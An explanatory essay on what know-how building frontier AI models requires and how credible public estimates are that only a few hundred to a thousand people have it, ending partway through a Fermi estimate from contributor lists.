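# How many people know how to build frontier AI models

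## What do people need to know to build a frontier AI model?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at the time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models by training a very large neural network on thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months, first to predict text and then to carry out tasks. This takes money, chips, data and know-how, the practical ability to turn a plan into a working model. Some industry leaders have claimed that only a few hundred people, or at most a thousand, have that ability. But competitors often match a new capability within months, which suggests that the knowledge spreads fairly easily.

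Whether those two observations conflict depends on what the know-how consists of. The closed labs publish little about it, so the best evidence comes from developers who release their models openly, most of whom work somewhat behind the frontier. Their records show what kinds of problems come up, but we can only infer how closely these resemble the problems at the closed labs.

### From raw text to a working model

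Building a model starts with data. A model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and raw tokens are easy to get. FineWeb, a public collection that the company Hugging Face released in 2024, holds about 15 trillion tokens, roughly as many as Meta used for its Llama 3 model that year, according to *How Hard Is It to Train a Large Language Model*, a survey of the technical obstacles. Choosing which tokens to train on is harder. FineWeb's educational subset has only 1.3 trillion tokens but gives better benchmark results than other collections ten times its size. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's long account of how it trained a small model, explains that adding scientific papers, which seem like ideal training text, can make small models worse because the papers are specialised and share one narrow style.

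Developers rarely publish the pipelines that filter, rewrite and generate their data. But the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, part of a university in Abu Dhabi, published the pipelines it used to generate about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text (text produced by other models). They accompany *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers six open models, the largest with 375 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network).

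The next step is to run small experiments, because nobody can afford to try every choice at full size. In these experiments, called ablations, teams do small training runs that differ in one choice and compare their loss. The loss is the average of −log *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers also fit formulas called scaling laws to many such runs to predict what a much larger run will achieve. According to the best-known scaling law, the Chinchilla result of 2022, the best use of a given compute budget is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 was trained on about 37 tokens per parameter, because giving a smaller model extra training makes it cheaper to use later.

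These predictions can be accurate. Percy Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reported that Marin, an open laboratory, publicly predicted a final loss of 2.252 before launching a large run, then achieved a lower one. A loss of 2.252 means giving the right token a probability of roughly 10%, as a geometric mean. The formulas and plenty of advice on running ablations are public, but deciding what to test and what to conclude from messy results takes practice. The K2 Team first planned to train its largest model on batches of 67 million tokens, close to the figure that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used for a run of similar length. In tests on three small models, halving the batch lowered the training loss by 2.7%, 5.1% and 3.4%. On text outside the training set, the loss fell by only 1.1% and 0.4% for two of the models and rose very slightly for the other.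 The team halved the batch, but another team could have kept the original plan after seeing the same results.

Some training faults rarely appear in small models. The Chinese machine-learning blog kexue.fm describes one that affects attention, the part of the network that weighs how relevant earlier tokens are to predicting the next one. The attention scores can grow until training collapses. In a model with 16 billion parameters, the scores rose for a while and then fell without intervention, but the problem is more common in very large models.

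The architecture, meaning how the parts of the network are arranged and connected, is probably the most public part of the work. The K2 Team took the depth and width of three of its models from Qwen3, a model family by the Chinese company Alibaba. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI started from the design of DeepSeek-V3 when it built Kimi K2. Hugging Face recommends starting from a proven design because other people have already spent years debugging it. Changing the design takes experience, since the parts interact in ways that are hard to predict. Hugging Face's rule is to change nothing until a test shows that the change helps.

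Then engineers have to spread the training over thousands of chips. Data parallelism gives each group of chips different text to process. Tensor parallelism cuts the model's matrices into slices that neighbouring chips compute together. Mixture-of-experts models use only a few of their many sub-networks on each token, and expert parallelism places different sub-networks on different chips. Every split saves memory but adds communication between chips, so a good layout depends on the cluster. The K2 Team kept tensor and expert parallelism inside groups of eight chips in one server, because only the links within a server could carry the traffic.

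Free software and manuals cover much of this knowledge. The "Ultra-Scale Playbook" draws on more than 4,000 experiments with up to 512 chips, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how to train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*. Llama 3 was trained on 16,384 chips, and at that size losing one percentage point of efficiency is like losing about 160 chips. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's engineers rewrote the low-level routines so that the same computation gives the same result down to the last bit, which makes it easier to trace the numerical cause when a training run goes wrong.

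Pretraining, the long stage of text prediction, produces a model that knows a lot but is awkward to use. Post-training shapes it into an assistant or agent, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever succeeded. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained a separate version for each of five areas, such as search and tool use, merged them into one model, and then used worked examples to fix the remaining gaps. The methods and code are public, but they did not transfer cleanly even among the team's own models. In the smallest model, reinforcement learning on mathematics made the outputs lose their variety, so the team alternated mathematics with coding. Two slightly larger models tended to fall into repetitive loops and needed an additional stage to fix this. Since the team had to adjust its own methods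 for each model size, outsiders who copy methods developed for a different model can expect to do the same.

Developers also need to evaluate the model throughout this work. Most benchmarks are public, but developers need to notice when a score is misleading. An early finished version of Marin's 32-billion-parameter model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, under the standard question format. Its score was reasonable under another format. Marin's engineers found that test questions had leaked into the training data in that other format, which made the standard one unfamiliar to the model. Because leaked questions usually raise scores, a less suspicious team might have concluded that its model was bad at arithmetic and looked for more mathematics to train on.

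### Ideas, insights, recipes and tacit knowledge

People may mean quite different things by a lab's secrets, and the attention fault that kexue.fm describes helps separate them. The idea that attention scores should not grow out of control fits in one sentence, so it spreads quickly.

An algorithmic insight is more specific. RAND, an American research institute, uses the term for a technique or design choice that makes AI systems better or cheaper to train or run. One example is QK-Norm, which changes how a model computes attention scores. Each score comes from multiplying two lists of numbers, a query *q* and a key *k*. QK-Norm rescales both before the multiplication, so the score can't become very large just because the numbers in *q* and *k* have grown. Once someone has explained why this helps, an engineer can add it in a few lines of code.

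A recipe is the full set of choices about data, architecture, settings and schedule behind one model. The recipe for the largest K2-Horizon model fills several tables. It includes 450,000 training steps of 34 million tokens each, the learning rate (which sets how far each update moves the parameters) and its warm-up, and a change of data mixture partway through. A complete recipe helps a lot, but it applies only to one model at one size on one kind of cluster.

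Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing or from others and find hard to write down. In model training, it includes the ability to judge whether jumps in a loss curve matter. When Marin's engineers showed their loss curve to other practitioners, some said the run was doomed, some hedged, and some thought the curve looked acceptable.

The concept of tacit knowledge comes from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Its classic demonstration is *The TEA Set* (1974), a study by the sociologist Harry Collins of how laboratories learned to build a laser. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, which other groups had tried and failed to achieve. The device was small and cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build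 another in a few days. Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later of five in North America. Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved. Of the twelve main links through which the technique spread, four involved someone changing workplace for a long period.

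Secrecy explains little of this. Collins found no sign of commercial or military secrecy about the design in Britain, although some of his subjects complained that details were withheld from articles, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a paper contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". A bigger difficulty was that the successful laboratories did not know which details mattered. One builder had four theories of how his laser worked, and they contradicted each other. In another case, the laboratory that supplied the design gave others equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One British group could not machine them that precisely and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly into shape from templates, and an American laboratory built one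 with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Conversely, one detail that looked trivial mattered a great deal. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalls that people working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made its lead to the electrode too long for the laser to fire. Anyone who had seen a working laser knew to build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the top.

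Collins allowed that a laboratory could in principle build the laser from publications, and mentioned a later article with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. The first group he knew of that tried to follow the article phoned its authors before doing anything else, and changed the electrode material as a result. Collins (2001) notes that researchers have since found tacit knowledge in biology and nuclear weapons design.

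The laser is a poor comparison for repeating an AI training run that someone has already documented in full. Training code, data and settings can be copied perfectly, so a developer with someone else's complete files gets much of what the British physicists had to travel for. The comparison is much better for the next run, at a larger size or with a new design, because the old settings become unreliable and people have to judge what has changed.

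### What the training logs record

Finished papers are a poor source for that judgement. In the lecture abstract *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Lewis Tunstall says that most of the decisions that mattered never make it into the final paper. Logbooks and retrospectives include more of them.

In 2022 Meta released a well-known training log for OPT-175B, its open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. The run used 992 chips for about two months. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, engineers replaced more than 100 machines, and effective use of the chips reached only 52 to 59%, according to *How Hard Is It to Train a Large Language Model*. Two years later Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips and counted 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. Roughly half involved the chips or their memory. Six times, a chip silently returned wrong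 numbers, an error that can spread through the whole model if nobody catches it. Effective training time still stayed above 90%, because Meta had by then built software to detect faults and save progress automatically, which handled much of what the OPT engineers had done by hand.

Marin's account of training its 32-billion-parameter model is the most candid of the recent accounts. The team scaled up a recipe that had worked at 8 billion parameters, and for about 70,000 steps training went well, apart from more loss spikes (sudden jumps in the loss) than the smaller model had shown. The engineers limited the size of each update in two ways, then had the system skip suspicious updates altogether. These measures made the spikes smaller but didn't eliminate them, and at 80,000 steps the spikes became unavoidable. The engineers rebuilt the internal records of the optimizer (the algorithm that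 computes each update), which helped for a few thousand steps. They then tried a different optimizer, but that run also failed.

Marin's engineers finally stopped the spikes by adding QK-Norm. They moved the weights from step 80,000 into an otherwise nearly identical architecture that included it, and the loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens. They already knew that other teams had reported that QK-Norm protects large models, but they did not know that this particular run needed it. They had left it out because their 8-billion-parameter run and a 70-billion-parameter trial had been stable without it, and they admit to some "hubris" in doing so. Meta appears to have trained larger models without QK-Norm, so the engineers still cannot say that it is strictly necessary.

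Late in the run, the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, while the validation loss barely changed. The team traced this to its method of shuffling the data, which had been feeding the model related documents together. Because of this fault and the leaked test questions, the engineers discarded a final stage of about a trillion tokens and redid it. Moving the run to an older type of chip when the newer ones became scarce took only a slight adjustment, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

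The K2 Team's records show that lessons from one run can fail on the next. In *K2-V2* (2025), the team's earlier model, the great majority of loss spikes came in the first 40% of training. In the K2-Horizon family, they came throughout training, probably because the team held the learning rate at its peak for longer. Engineers or their monitoring software rewound the largest model's run to an earlier saved copy 40 times. The deepest of these rollbacks discarded 4,217 steps, or around 140 billion tokens.

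Other teams report far more stable training runs. According to *Mechanism-Driven Monitors for Preemptive Detection of LLM Training Instability* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 needed no rollbacks, and Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike because its modified optimizer kept attention scores from growing too large. According to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the Chinese company StepFun limited its run to one spike by monitoring for three specific faults. One of these, the "death" of some of the model's sub-networks, can happen while the usual statistics still look normal.

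These smooth runs show that skill makes a visible difference, since teams with similar public knowledge got very different runs. They also show that skill is turning into published technique, because anyone can now use the modified optimizer and the list of faults. But according to *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), the standard remedies can steady training without necessarily revealing what causes the spikes. The laser builder with his four theories was in a similar position. Experience can therefore still matter whenever a remedy stops working.

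### Who holds the know-how

No single person needs to know all of this, and probably very few do. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek engineers used a formal theorem-solver to check index arithmetic in chip code. That work has almost nothing in common with deciding how much synthetic mathematics to include in the training data, or with building simulated users for reinforcement learning. An expert in one of these may be a beginner at another.

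Much of the know-how is also recorded in code, tools and experiment logs. The K2 Team's release contains 17 code repositories, 380 saved copies of its models and the logs of 58 training runs. DeepSeek-V4 runs on a training framework that the company developed for DeepSeek-V3. Newcomers can use such material to start where the last team stopped, but they cannot always tell from it how to use the tools or why they were built that way. The K2 Team's monitor restarts a run when the loss crosses fixed thresholds, and someone has to reset those thresholds whenever the normal range of the loss changes. The team's framework leaves out pipeline parallelism, a common way of dividing a model's layers among chips, because of a measurement from the previous project. Someone reading only the code would have to guess that reason.

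So the question of how many people hold the know-how can mean at least three things, and the answers could differ enormously.

Knowing how to build a frontier model can mean being able to direct a whole training run. The people who can do this could choose the model's size, data and training schedule, recognise when training is going wrong, and decide whether to fix the problem, return to an earlier checkpoint or abandon a run that has already cost a great deal of money. This takes broad knowledge and experience of earlier runs, and acquiring either depends on having worked where such runs happen.

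Knowing how to build a frontier AI model can mean mastering one component of a current recipe, such as the data pipeline, the reinforcement-learning environments or the chip-level code. More people must have this knowledge than know the whole recipe, since every frontier run needs specialists in each component. Most of these specialists could not build a model alone.

Knowing how to build a frontier model can also mean being able to train a good model from public methods, given enough chips. Hugging Face's engineers guess that two or three people would probably be enough today for the main pretraining work on a model like Llama 3, which was near the frontier in 2024. People with this ability can reproduce roughly what the leaders could do a couple of years earlier, but they may never have seen a current frontier recipe.

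The three groups overlap, but they are not neat subsets of one another. Someone who writes excellent chip code may never have trained a complete model, while someone in a small open project may have handled every stage at modest scale. A team can also have know-how that no single member has, so counting able people, under any of the three definitions, only partly measures what a laboratory can do.

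## Where do the estimates of a few hundred or a thousand people come from?

The best-known estimates come mostly from people who were hiring AI researchers at the time. One of the earliest came from Naveen Rao, then head of generative AI at Databricks, which sells data storage and AI tools to businesses. He told the Wall Street Journal, in an article that the news digest OODA Loop had excerpted by July 2024, that Databricks had no trouble finding software engineers. Candidates who had trained large language models from scratch, or who could help solve problems such as hallucination (models making things up), were much rarer. He thought there might be only a couple of hundred of them.

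This remark was about a shortlist for jobs, and its two criteria are looser than they first appear because neither requires experience with frontier models. The engineers at Marin and Hugging Face would meet the first because they have trained language models from scratch, and a specialist in hallucination could meet the second without ever having trained a model.

Rao's other figure comes from a 20 December 2024 interview for The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started*. The interviewer, Alex Heath, asked whether fewer than 1,000 researchers were able to build a new frontier model. "Yeah," Rao answered. "That's why the talent war is so hot." Heath supplied the number, and it was only an upper limit, so Rao's answer is consistent with the earlier estimate of a couple of hundred but also with 900.

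Rao also left many people out of this group. He said that scaling up a model takes "infrastructure talent" rather than AI talent, and he saw the supply of infrastructure people growing. Top researchers were harder to find, and he compared the search for one to looking for the basketball player LeBron James. But one of his examples of a person worth almost any price was an AI chip programmer who had moved to OpenAI and whose code, he thought, had saved billions of dollars. That programmer seems to be infrastructure talent, so Rao's boundary is hard to apply.

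### The question put to David Luan

Eight months later, Heath asked a similar question of David Luan, who ran Amazon's artificial general intelligence (AGI) lab in San Francisco. In the interview, published in August 2025 as *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, Heath asked how many people could "actually build and conceptualize training a frontier model, holistically". Luan said it depended on how generous one wanted to be. He would trust fewer than 150 people with "a giant dollar amount of compute" to do it. He thought perhaps another 500 would be extremely valuable contributors if the project already had enough of the 150.

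Those two groups add up to about 650. Heath then said the total was still under 1,000, and Luan agreed that it probably was. Heath suggested that number to both Rao and Luan, so their answers give it less independent support than they seem to.

Luan's 150 are the people who could direct a whole training run. He said that a company writing a word processor can assign the save feature to one engineer and cloud storage to another. A model, however, is a single set of weights, so choices made in pretraining, post-training and making the model run fast affect one another, sometimes unpredictably. He therefore wanted every project to include a few people who had learned from earlier training attempts.

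Luan also expected the number of people with "a seat at the table" at the best-funded projects to stay somewhat capped, because large teams work badly when every decision affects every other. His estimate could therefore be low partly because there are few seats. Someone who could direct a frontier run but has never had the chance would have trouble proving it, and Luan would have little reason to trust that person with the money. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, gave a similar explanation for his company's pay offers in 2025. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, he told employees that Meta was hiring for "a small number of leadership roles" and that the people filling them commanded a premium.

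### A range from a few dozen to a thousand

Reuters published the widest estimate in May 2025. Its reporters spoke to a dozen people who had taken part in recruiting AI researchers. Eight sources gave estimates of the elite group's size that ranged from a few dozen to around a thousand people.

The sources were counting star "individual contributors", researchers valued for their own work rather than for managing others. Their estimate rests on the belief that a very small number of these researchers contributed far more than everyone else to the development of language models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had expressed the same belief in late 2023, when he wrote admiringly of "10,000x engineer/researchers". People who hold this belief strongly will probably name a few dozen stars, and people who think the contributions were spread more evenly will name more. A count of stars could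 also include people who fail Luan's test, because someone who had one of the ideas that made today's models possible may not be able to run a training project.

### Counting people who know secrets

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the leading American labs protect their work far too weakly against Chinese espionage. He wrote that "thousands of people" across the labs had access to the most important secrets. He thought that probably only dozens needed the key implementation details of a given breakthrough at a given lab, although more would need the basic idea. He was not estimating a hiring pool, and he gave no basis for either number. He may have been generalising from what he saw at OpenAI.

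Thousands of people can have access even if Luan would trust fewer than 150, because access alone doesn't make people able to use what they have seen. Aschenbrenner thought that someone could pass many key secrets to a competitor in a short conversation, but he was mainly describing algorithmic insights, whereas Luan was describing experience.

His "dozens" can't easily be turned into a total either. Suppose, for illustration, that five labs each have ten important breakthroughs and that 30 people need to know the details of each one. The total is 1,500 people if nobody works on more than one breakthrough, but only 150 if the same 30 people at each lab work on all ten.

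### How the numbers changed in the press

By 2026 the figure of a few hundred was appearing without a source. Mealha (2026) wrote in the Euronews article *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes* that "perhaps only a few hundred people" could currently build frontier AI systems at scale. The Romanian outlet Mediafax retold his article and credited the figure to "experts". It also changed "at scale", which in AI means with very large amounts of compute and data, to "on a global scale".

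Digital Watch's *Silicon Valley fights over AI elite* had similarly presented the Reuters range as what "experts estimate", though the range came from eight anonymous sources who disagreed with one another.

Rao's early figure may also have changed meaning when it was repeated. In Blaze Media's *Just hundreds of people control Earth's future. What do they want?*, the essayist Stephen Pimentel credited Rao with observing that "only a couple hundred people in the world" had the deep expertise to train cutting-edge models. Pimentel didn't say when or where Rao had said this, so readers couldn't tell how old the number was. If it came from the 2024 interview, a count of people who had trained some language model had become a count of people who could train one of the best.

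Other recent coverage gives no numbers. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (August 2026) refers only to "a small group of researchers".

The table sets out the figures in order of date, with what each speaker stood to gain.

| Speaker | Date | Number | What is counted | Evidence offered | Interest in the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naveen Rao, Databricks | By July 2024 | A couple of hundred | Candidates who have trained language models from scratch or can help solve problems such as hallucination | None beyond his hiring experience | Recruits such people |
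| Leopold Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Thousands | People with access to the labs' most important secrets | None | Wants much stricter security |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Dozens | People who need the details of one breakthrough at one lab | None | Wants to show that secrecy is practical |
| Naveen Rao, Databricks | December 2024 | Under 1,000 | Researchers who can build a new frontier model | None; agreed to the interviewer's number | Recruits such people; his company was raising money to buy out employees' shares |
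| Eight unnamed sources, Reuters | May 2025 | A few dozen to about 1,000 | Star individual contributors | A belief that a few people made most of the difference | Unknown for each source; Reuters interviewed people involved in recruiting |
| David Luan, Amazon | August 2025 | Under 150 | People he would trust to train a frontier model with very large compute | Personal judgement | Recruits such people; had sold his start-up's talent to Amazon |
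| David Luan, Amazon | August 2025 | About 500 more | Very valuable contributors alongside the 150 | Personal judgement | As above |
| David Luan, Amazon | August 2025 | Under 1,000 | Both groups together | Agreed to the interviewer's number | As above |
| Mealha, Euronews | May 2026 | Perhaps a few hundred | People who can build frontier systems at scale | None | None evident |

None of these speakers cited a published count or described a method that others could repeat. Journalists have obtained estimates of that kind for other questions about the labs. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the London firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together employed more than 11,000 people, 373 of them working full time on safety. Three of the labs said the safety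 figures were too low but declined to supply their own. One thousand people would be about 9% of that workforce and 150 would be a little over 1%, though many of the 11,000 employees do work unrelated to building models.

### How much the speakers know

Recruiters could still be right without having counted anyone. Luan led research and engineering teams at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, when it built GPT-2 and GPT-3. He then led Google's language-model work and co-founded a start-up, Adept, before joining Amazon. He has probably worked with, hired or tried to hire many of the people who have directed large training runs. A group of fewer than 150 is also small enough that he could have thought of its members by name. He couldn't have done that for the 500 others, so the smaller number is probably more reliable.

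But recruiters mostly see the people they could plausibly hire. When Heath asked Rao who was setting the market rate for AI talent, Rao named OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft, all of them American. He might not have counted an engineer in Hangzhou who would never apply to Databricks. In his own interview, Luan praised DeepSeek for jumping straight to reasoning models, but he didn't say whether his 150 included its researchers. It seems safest to treat both figures as estimates of the pool that American labs compete for.

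Both had reasons to emphasise scarcity. Databricks was raising $10 billion when Rao gave his interview, almost all of it to buy vested shares from employees, and he agreed that competition for talent was helping to push up AI companies' valuations. He also defended the huge sums companies were paying for start-ups with concentrated talent, having sold his own, MosaicML, to Databricks for $1.3 billion the year before. In June 2024 Amazon hired Luan and several of his co-founders and licensed Adept's technology, as CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs* recounts. Luan told Heath that the prices companies paid for experienced people were "totally rational" because there were so few of them.

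Both men have since left to start something new. Bloomberg's *Databricks AI Chief to Exit, Launch a New Computer Startup* (2025) reported that Rao was in early talks with investors, and *Amazon's AGI lab leader is leaving* (Bonifield, 2026) quoted Luan's plan "to cook up something new". Founders benefit if investors think that expertise like theirs is rare. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, written by an investor in the industry, described a new group of companies that emphasized talent over the scale of their compute. But both men left months after the interviews, so their departures are weak evidence of what they had in mind at the time.

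Some incentives also work against giving a low number. An employer that says hardly anyone can do a job gives its staff a good argument for a raise. It helped Aschenbrenner's case to say that thousands of people have access, which makes the danger of leaks look urgent, and that dozens need the details, which makes his remedy look feasible. Both figures could still be right, but readers can't check them.

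### What the pay offers show

Companies have offered pay that fits the claims of scarcity. Sources told Reuters that top researchers at OpenAI regularly received more than $10 million a year and that Google DeepMind had offered packages of $20 million. By comparison, top engineers at large technology companies averaged about $540,000 in salary and equity. Some of the highest reported figures are disputed. A Meta spokesperson said reports of packages worth up to $300 million over four years were false.

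Even reliable pay figures would mostly measure what a person is worth to a particular company. A researcher's good idea is worth more to a company that uses more compute. If a company spends $10 billion on compute, a change that saves 1% is worth $100 million, but the same change is worth almost nothing to a small lab. Avi Goldfarb, a professor at the University of Toronto, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that $100 million could be a reasonable price for an AI superstar at Meta, which made a profit of $62.4 billion in 2024. A company in that position might pay enormous sums for someone slightly better than the next candidate, even if thousands of people could do the job adequately. The offers are therefore poor evidence of how many other people could build a frontier model.

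### How quickly the number could grow

Luan thought the group was easier to join than its size suggests. He told Heath that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier, and he called it "really counterintuitive" that so few people knew what they were doing when it took so few years to learn. He said that recruits from physics, quantitative finance or undergraduate research could make a large difference very quickly. He had an interest in saying so, since Amazon was advertising places in his lab to people from other disciplines such as physics. But a data firm also told Reuters that Anthropic was hiring theoretical physicists, and an OpenAI researcher told Reuters that talent was arriving "from all fields".

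According to Newser's *Bidding Wars for AI's Top Talent Would Make an NBA Star Blush*, Bloomberg's Kurt Wagner argues that the boom in AI pay will be short-lived, partly because more people will acquire the skills.

If it takes about three or four years to become an expert, many people who entered the field in the rush after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would have become experts between late 2025 and late 2026, after Luan gave his estimate. His 500 valuable contributors were presumably even closer to joining the 150. But the newcomers he described had succeeded by working with the right people on the right problems, and most of the right people work at a handful of labs. The number of others who have followed these newcomers depends on how many places those labs had, and Luan expected the places to grow more slowly than the number of people who wanted them.

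## How many people does the public record point to?

The published estimates rest on judgement, but a rough count is possible because many developers credit their staff by name in the technical reports released with their models. These lists and a few press figures on staff numbers can support separate estimates of how many people can direct a whole training run, how many have mastered one component of a current recipe, and how many can train a good model from public methods. Several steps still depend on judgement, so every input below has a low, a central and a high value.

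### What the contributor lists contain

DeepSeek's lists are the most useful because the company published two, about five months apart, under the same headings. *DeepSeek-V4* (April 2026) lists 270 people in research and engineering, by a hand count. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) lists 465.

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which describes a family of models, has a much longer list of 3,295 authors, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*. Smaller teams tend to give more detail about who did what. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) separates core contributors to a South Korean model from other contributors. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026), on that model's successor, sorts people by job instead. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues,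 2026) names a core group for a specialised coding model and lists its leaders and advisers separately.

| Model | Date | People credited |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | July 2025 | 3,295 authors |
| A.X K1 | January 2026 | 25 core contributors, 35 other contributors |
| IQuest-Coder-V1 | March 2026 | 8 core contributors, 24 other contributors, 6 leaders and advisers, 1 corresponding author |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | 270 in research and engineering, 48 in business and compliance |
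| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 18 in model engineering, 20 in data engineering, 2 in computing infrastructure, 3 in business and compliance |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 465 in research and engineering, about 125 in business and compliance |

Multiplying any of these numbers by the number of laboratories would be a mistake, because developers differ greatly in whom they credit. Three of the 35 "other contributors" to A.X K1 have the same names as the three business and compliance staff on the A.X K2 list. DeepSeek credited at least six people with research and engineering in April but listed them under business and compliance by September. The IQuest list of contributors ends with the name of the model, "IQuest Coder".

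Of the 25 core contributors to A.X K1, 18 appear again in the A.X K2 report, 14 as model engineers, two working on data and two on computing infrastructure. They were presumably all important to the project, but being called "core" doesn't mean that any one of them could have run it.

Credit rules can change within one company too. Stanford University's Hoover Institution examined DeepSeek's papers and found that the first had 86 authors and listed some other people only as contributors. Forty of those contributors became authors of later papers. The second paper had separate headings for business, for research and engineering, and for data annotation (labelling training examples). The 2026 lists have no heading for annotators, so readers can't tell whether DeepSeek merged them into another group or stopped crediting them.

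Long lists can also grow much faster than expertise. About 240 people appear as researchers or engineers on both of DeepSeek's 2026 lists, so some 220 of the September names are new. Some of the new people probably worked on parts that needed extra staff, such as the image encoder that DeepSeek trained from scratch for the later model. DeepSeek says the later stages of training used no new algorithms and all the substantive changes were in the data pipeline, so many of the newcomers may have built tasks and training environments. That could make them specialists in a component, but five months is very little time to learn to direct a run.

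In a more recent study, the Hoover Institution found that DeepSeek's pool of authors had grown from 223 to 356 in a year, and that the 31 people who appeared on all seven papers it examined were still there. Nobody hired after the first paper can join this "Key Team", so its steady size shows that DeepSeek kept these people, but it doesn't show how many others have since gained comparable experience. The 31 have probably been through more of DeepSeek's training runs than anyone else, which is the kind of experience Luan asked for.

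### What staff numbers add

Some firms publish no list of contributors, so the public record on them consists mostly of press reports about total staff. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed sources, that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000, hiring largely in product development, engineering, research and sales. There is no breakdown of the 4,500, which includes salespeople as well as people who design training runs.

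Figures for other laboratories are less reliable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, had to estimate the current size of OpenAI and Anthropic because the companies' staff numbers become public only occasionally. A newly reported figure may also be months old.

Older headcounts limit how many people can have long experience. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, the month before it released GPT-4, and 770 late that year, according to The Information. Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 over the same year. Even if nobody had left OpenAI since, at least 82% of its 4,500 employees in 2026 would have joined after late 2023. A laboratory's headcount can multiply by nearly six in under two and a half years, but the number of people who have seen several generations of models through to release can't grow that fast.

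Surveys of the wider workforce don't fill the gap, because they measure degrees and job adverts rather than experience of training runs. The *AI Talent Report*, by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, counted 205 doctorates in artificial intelligence and 1,484 in computer science awarded in the United States in 2022. The council treated these as a proxy for the supply of skills and noted that OpenAI had hired researchers straight out of high school. The figures help in estimating how many people could train a model from public methods, but hardly at all in estimating how many could run a frontier project.

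### Four inputs

For the first two kinds of know-how, the estimate is *N* = *L* × *p* × (1 − *d*) × (1 + *e*). Here *L* is the number of laboratories at or near the frontier, *p* is the average number of people with the know-how at each laboratory, *d* is the share who would appear at two laboratories, and *e* is the number of people with the know-how who have left for other work, as a fraction of those still inside.

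The low value for the number of laboratories is 5: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The central value is 11, which adds the companies that Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* calls "China's six leading AI firms". The high value is 15, to allow for Amazon, Microsoft and two developers elsewhere.

Defining the frontier by compute would give a lower number. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that in a typical year only three notable models had used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. Its median projection grows by 11% a year to 11 models in 2030, which implies about seven in 2026. One laboratory can release several of them. But compute is a strict test of know-how. DeepSeek estimated in *DeepSeek-V4* that its model was only three to six months behind the best, and it would be odd to say that its engineers know nothing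 about building frontier models. The central value therefore includes the Chinese firms.

**People per laboratory who could direct a run.** The central value is 15, about half of DeepSeek's 31 veterans, assuming the other half are specialists who have worked on many runs without directing one. The low value is 5, which would fit a laboratory where a handful of people make every large decision. The high value is 50, about a tenth of DeepSeek's current research and engineering list, to allow for people who joined after the first paper and for large American laboratories that train several models at once.

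The central estimate is that 400 people per laboratory have mastered a component. It assumes 240 at each Chinese firm, the number of people on both of DeepSeek's 2026 lists, and 600 at each of the five American laboratories. The 600 is a guess, and would be about 13% of all staff at OpenAI. The low estimate is 150, which would be only one in 30 OpenAI employees. The high estimate is 1,000, which is less than a third of the number of people on the Gemini author list but more than twice the number on DeepSeek's.

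**Double counting and departures.** DeepSeek marks people who have left. In April, 10 of the 270 researchers and engineers were marked, as TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026) also reported. In September, 9 of the 465 were marked, 7 of whom had not been marked in April. About 2.7% of the April staff therefore left in five months, or between 6% and 7% a year. In the A.X K1 list, 10 of 60 people (17%) had already changed affiliation when the report came out.

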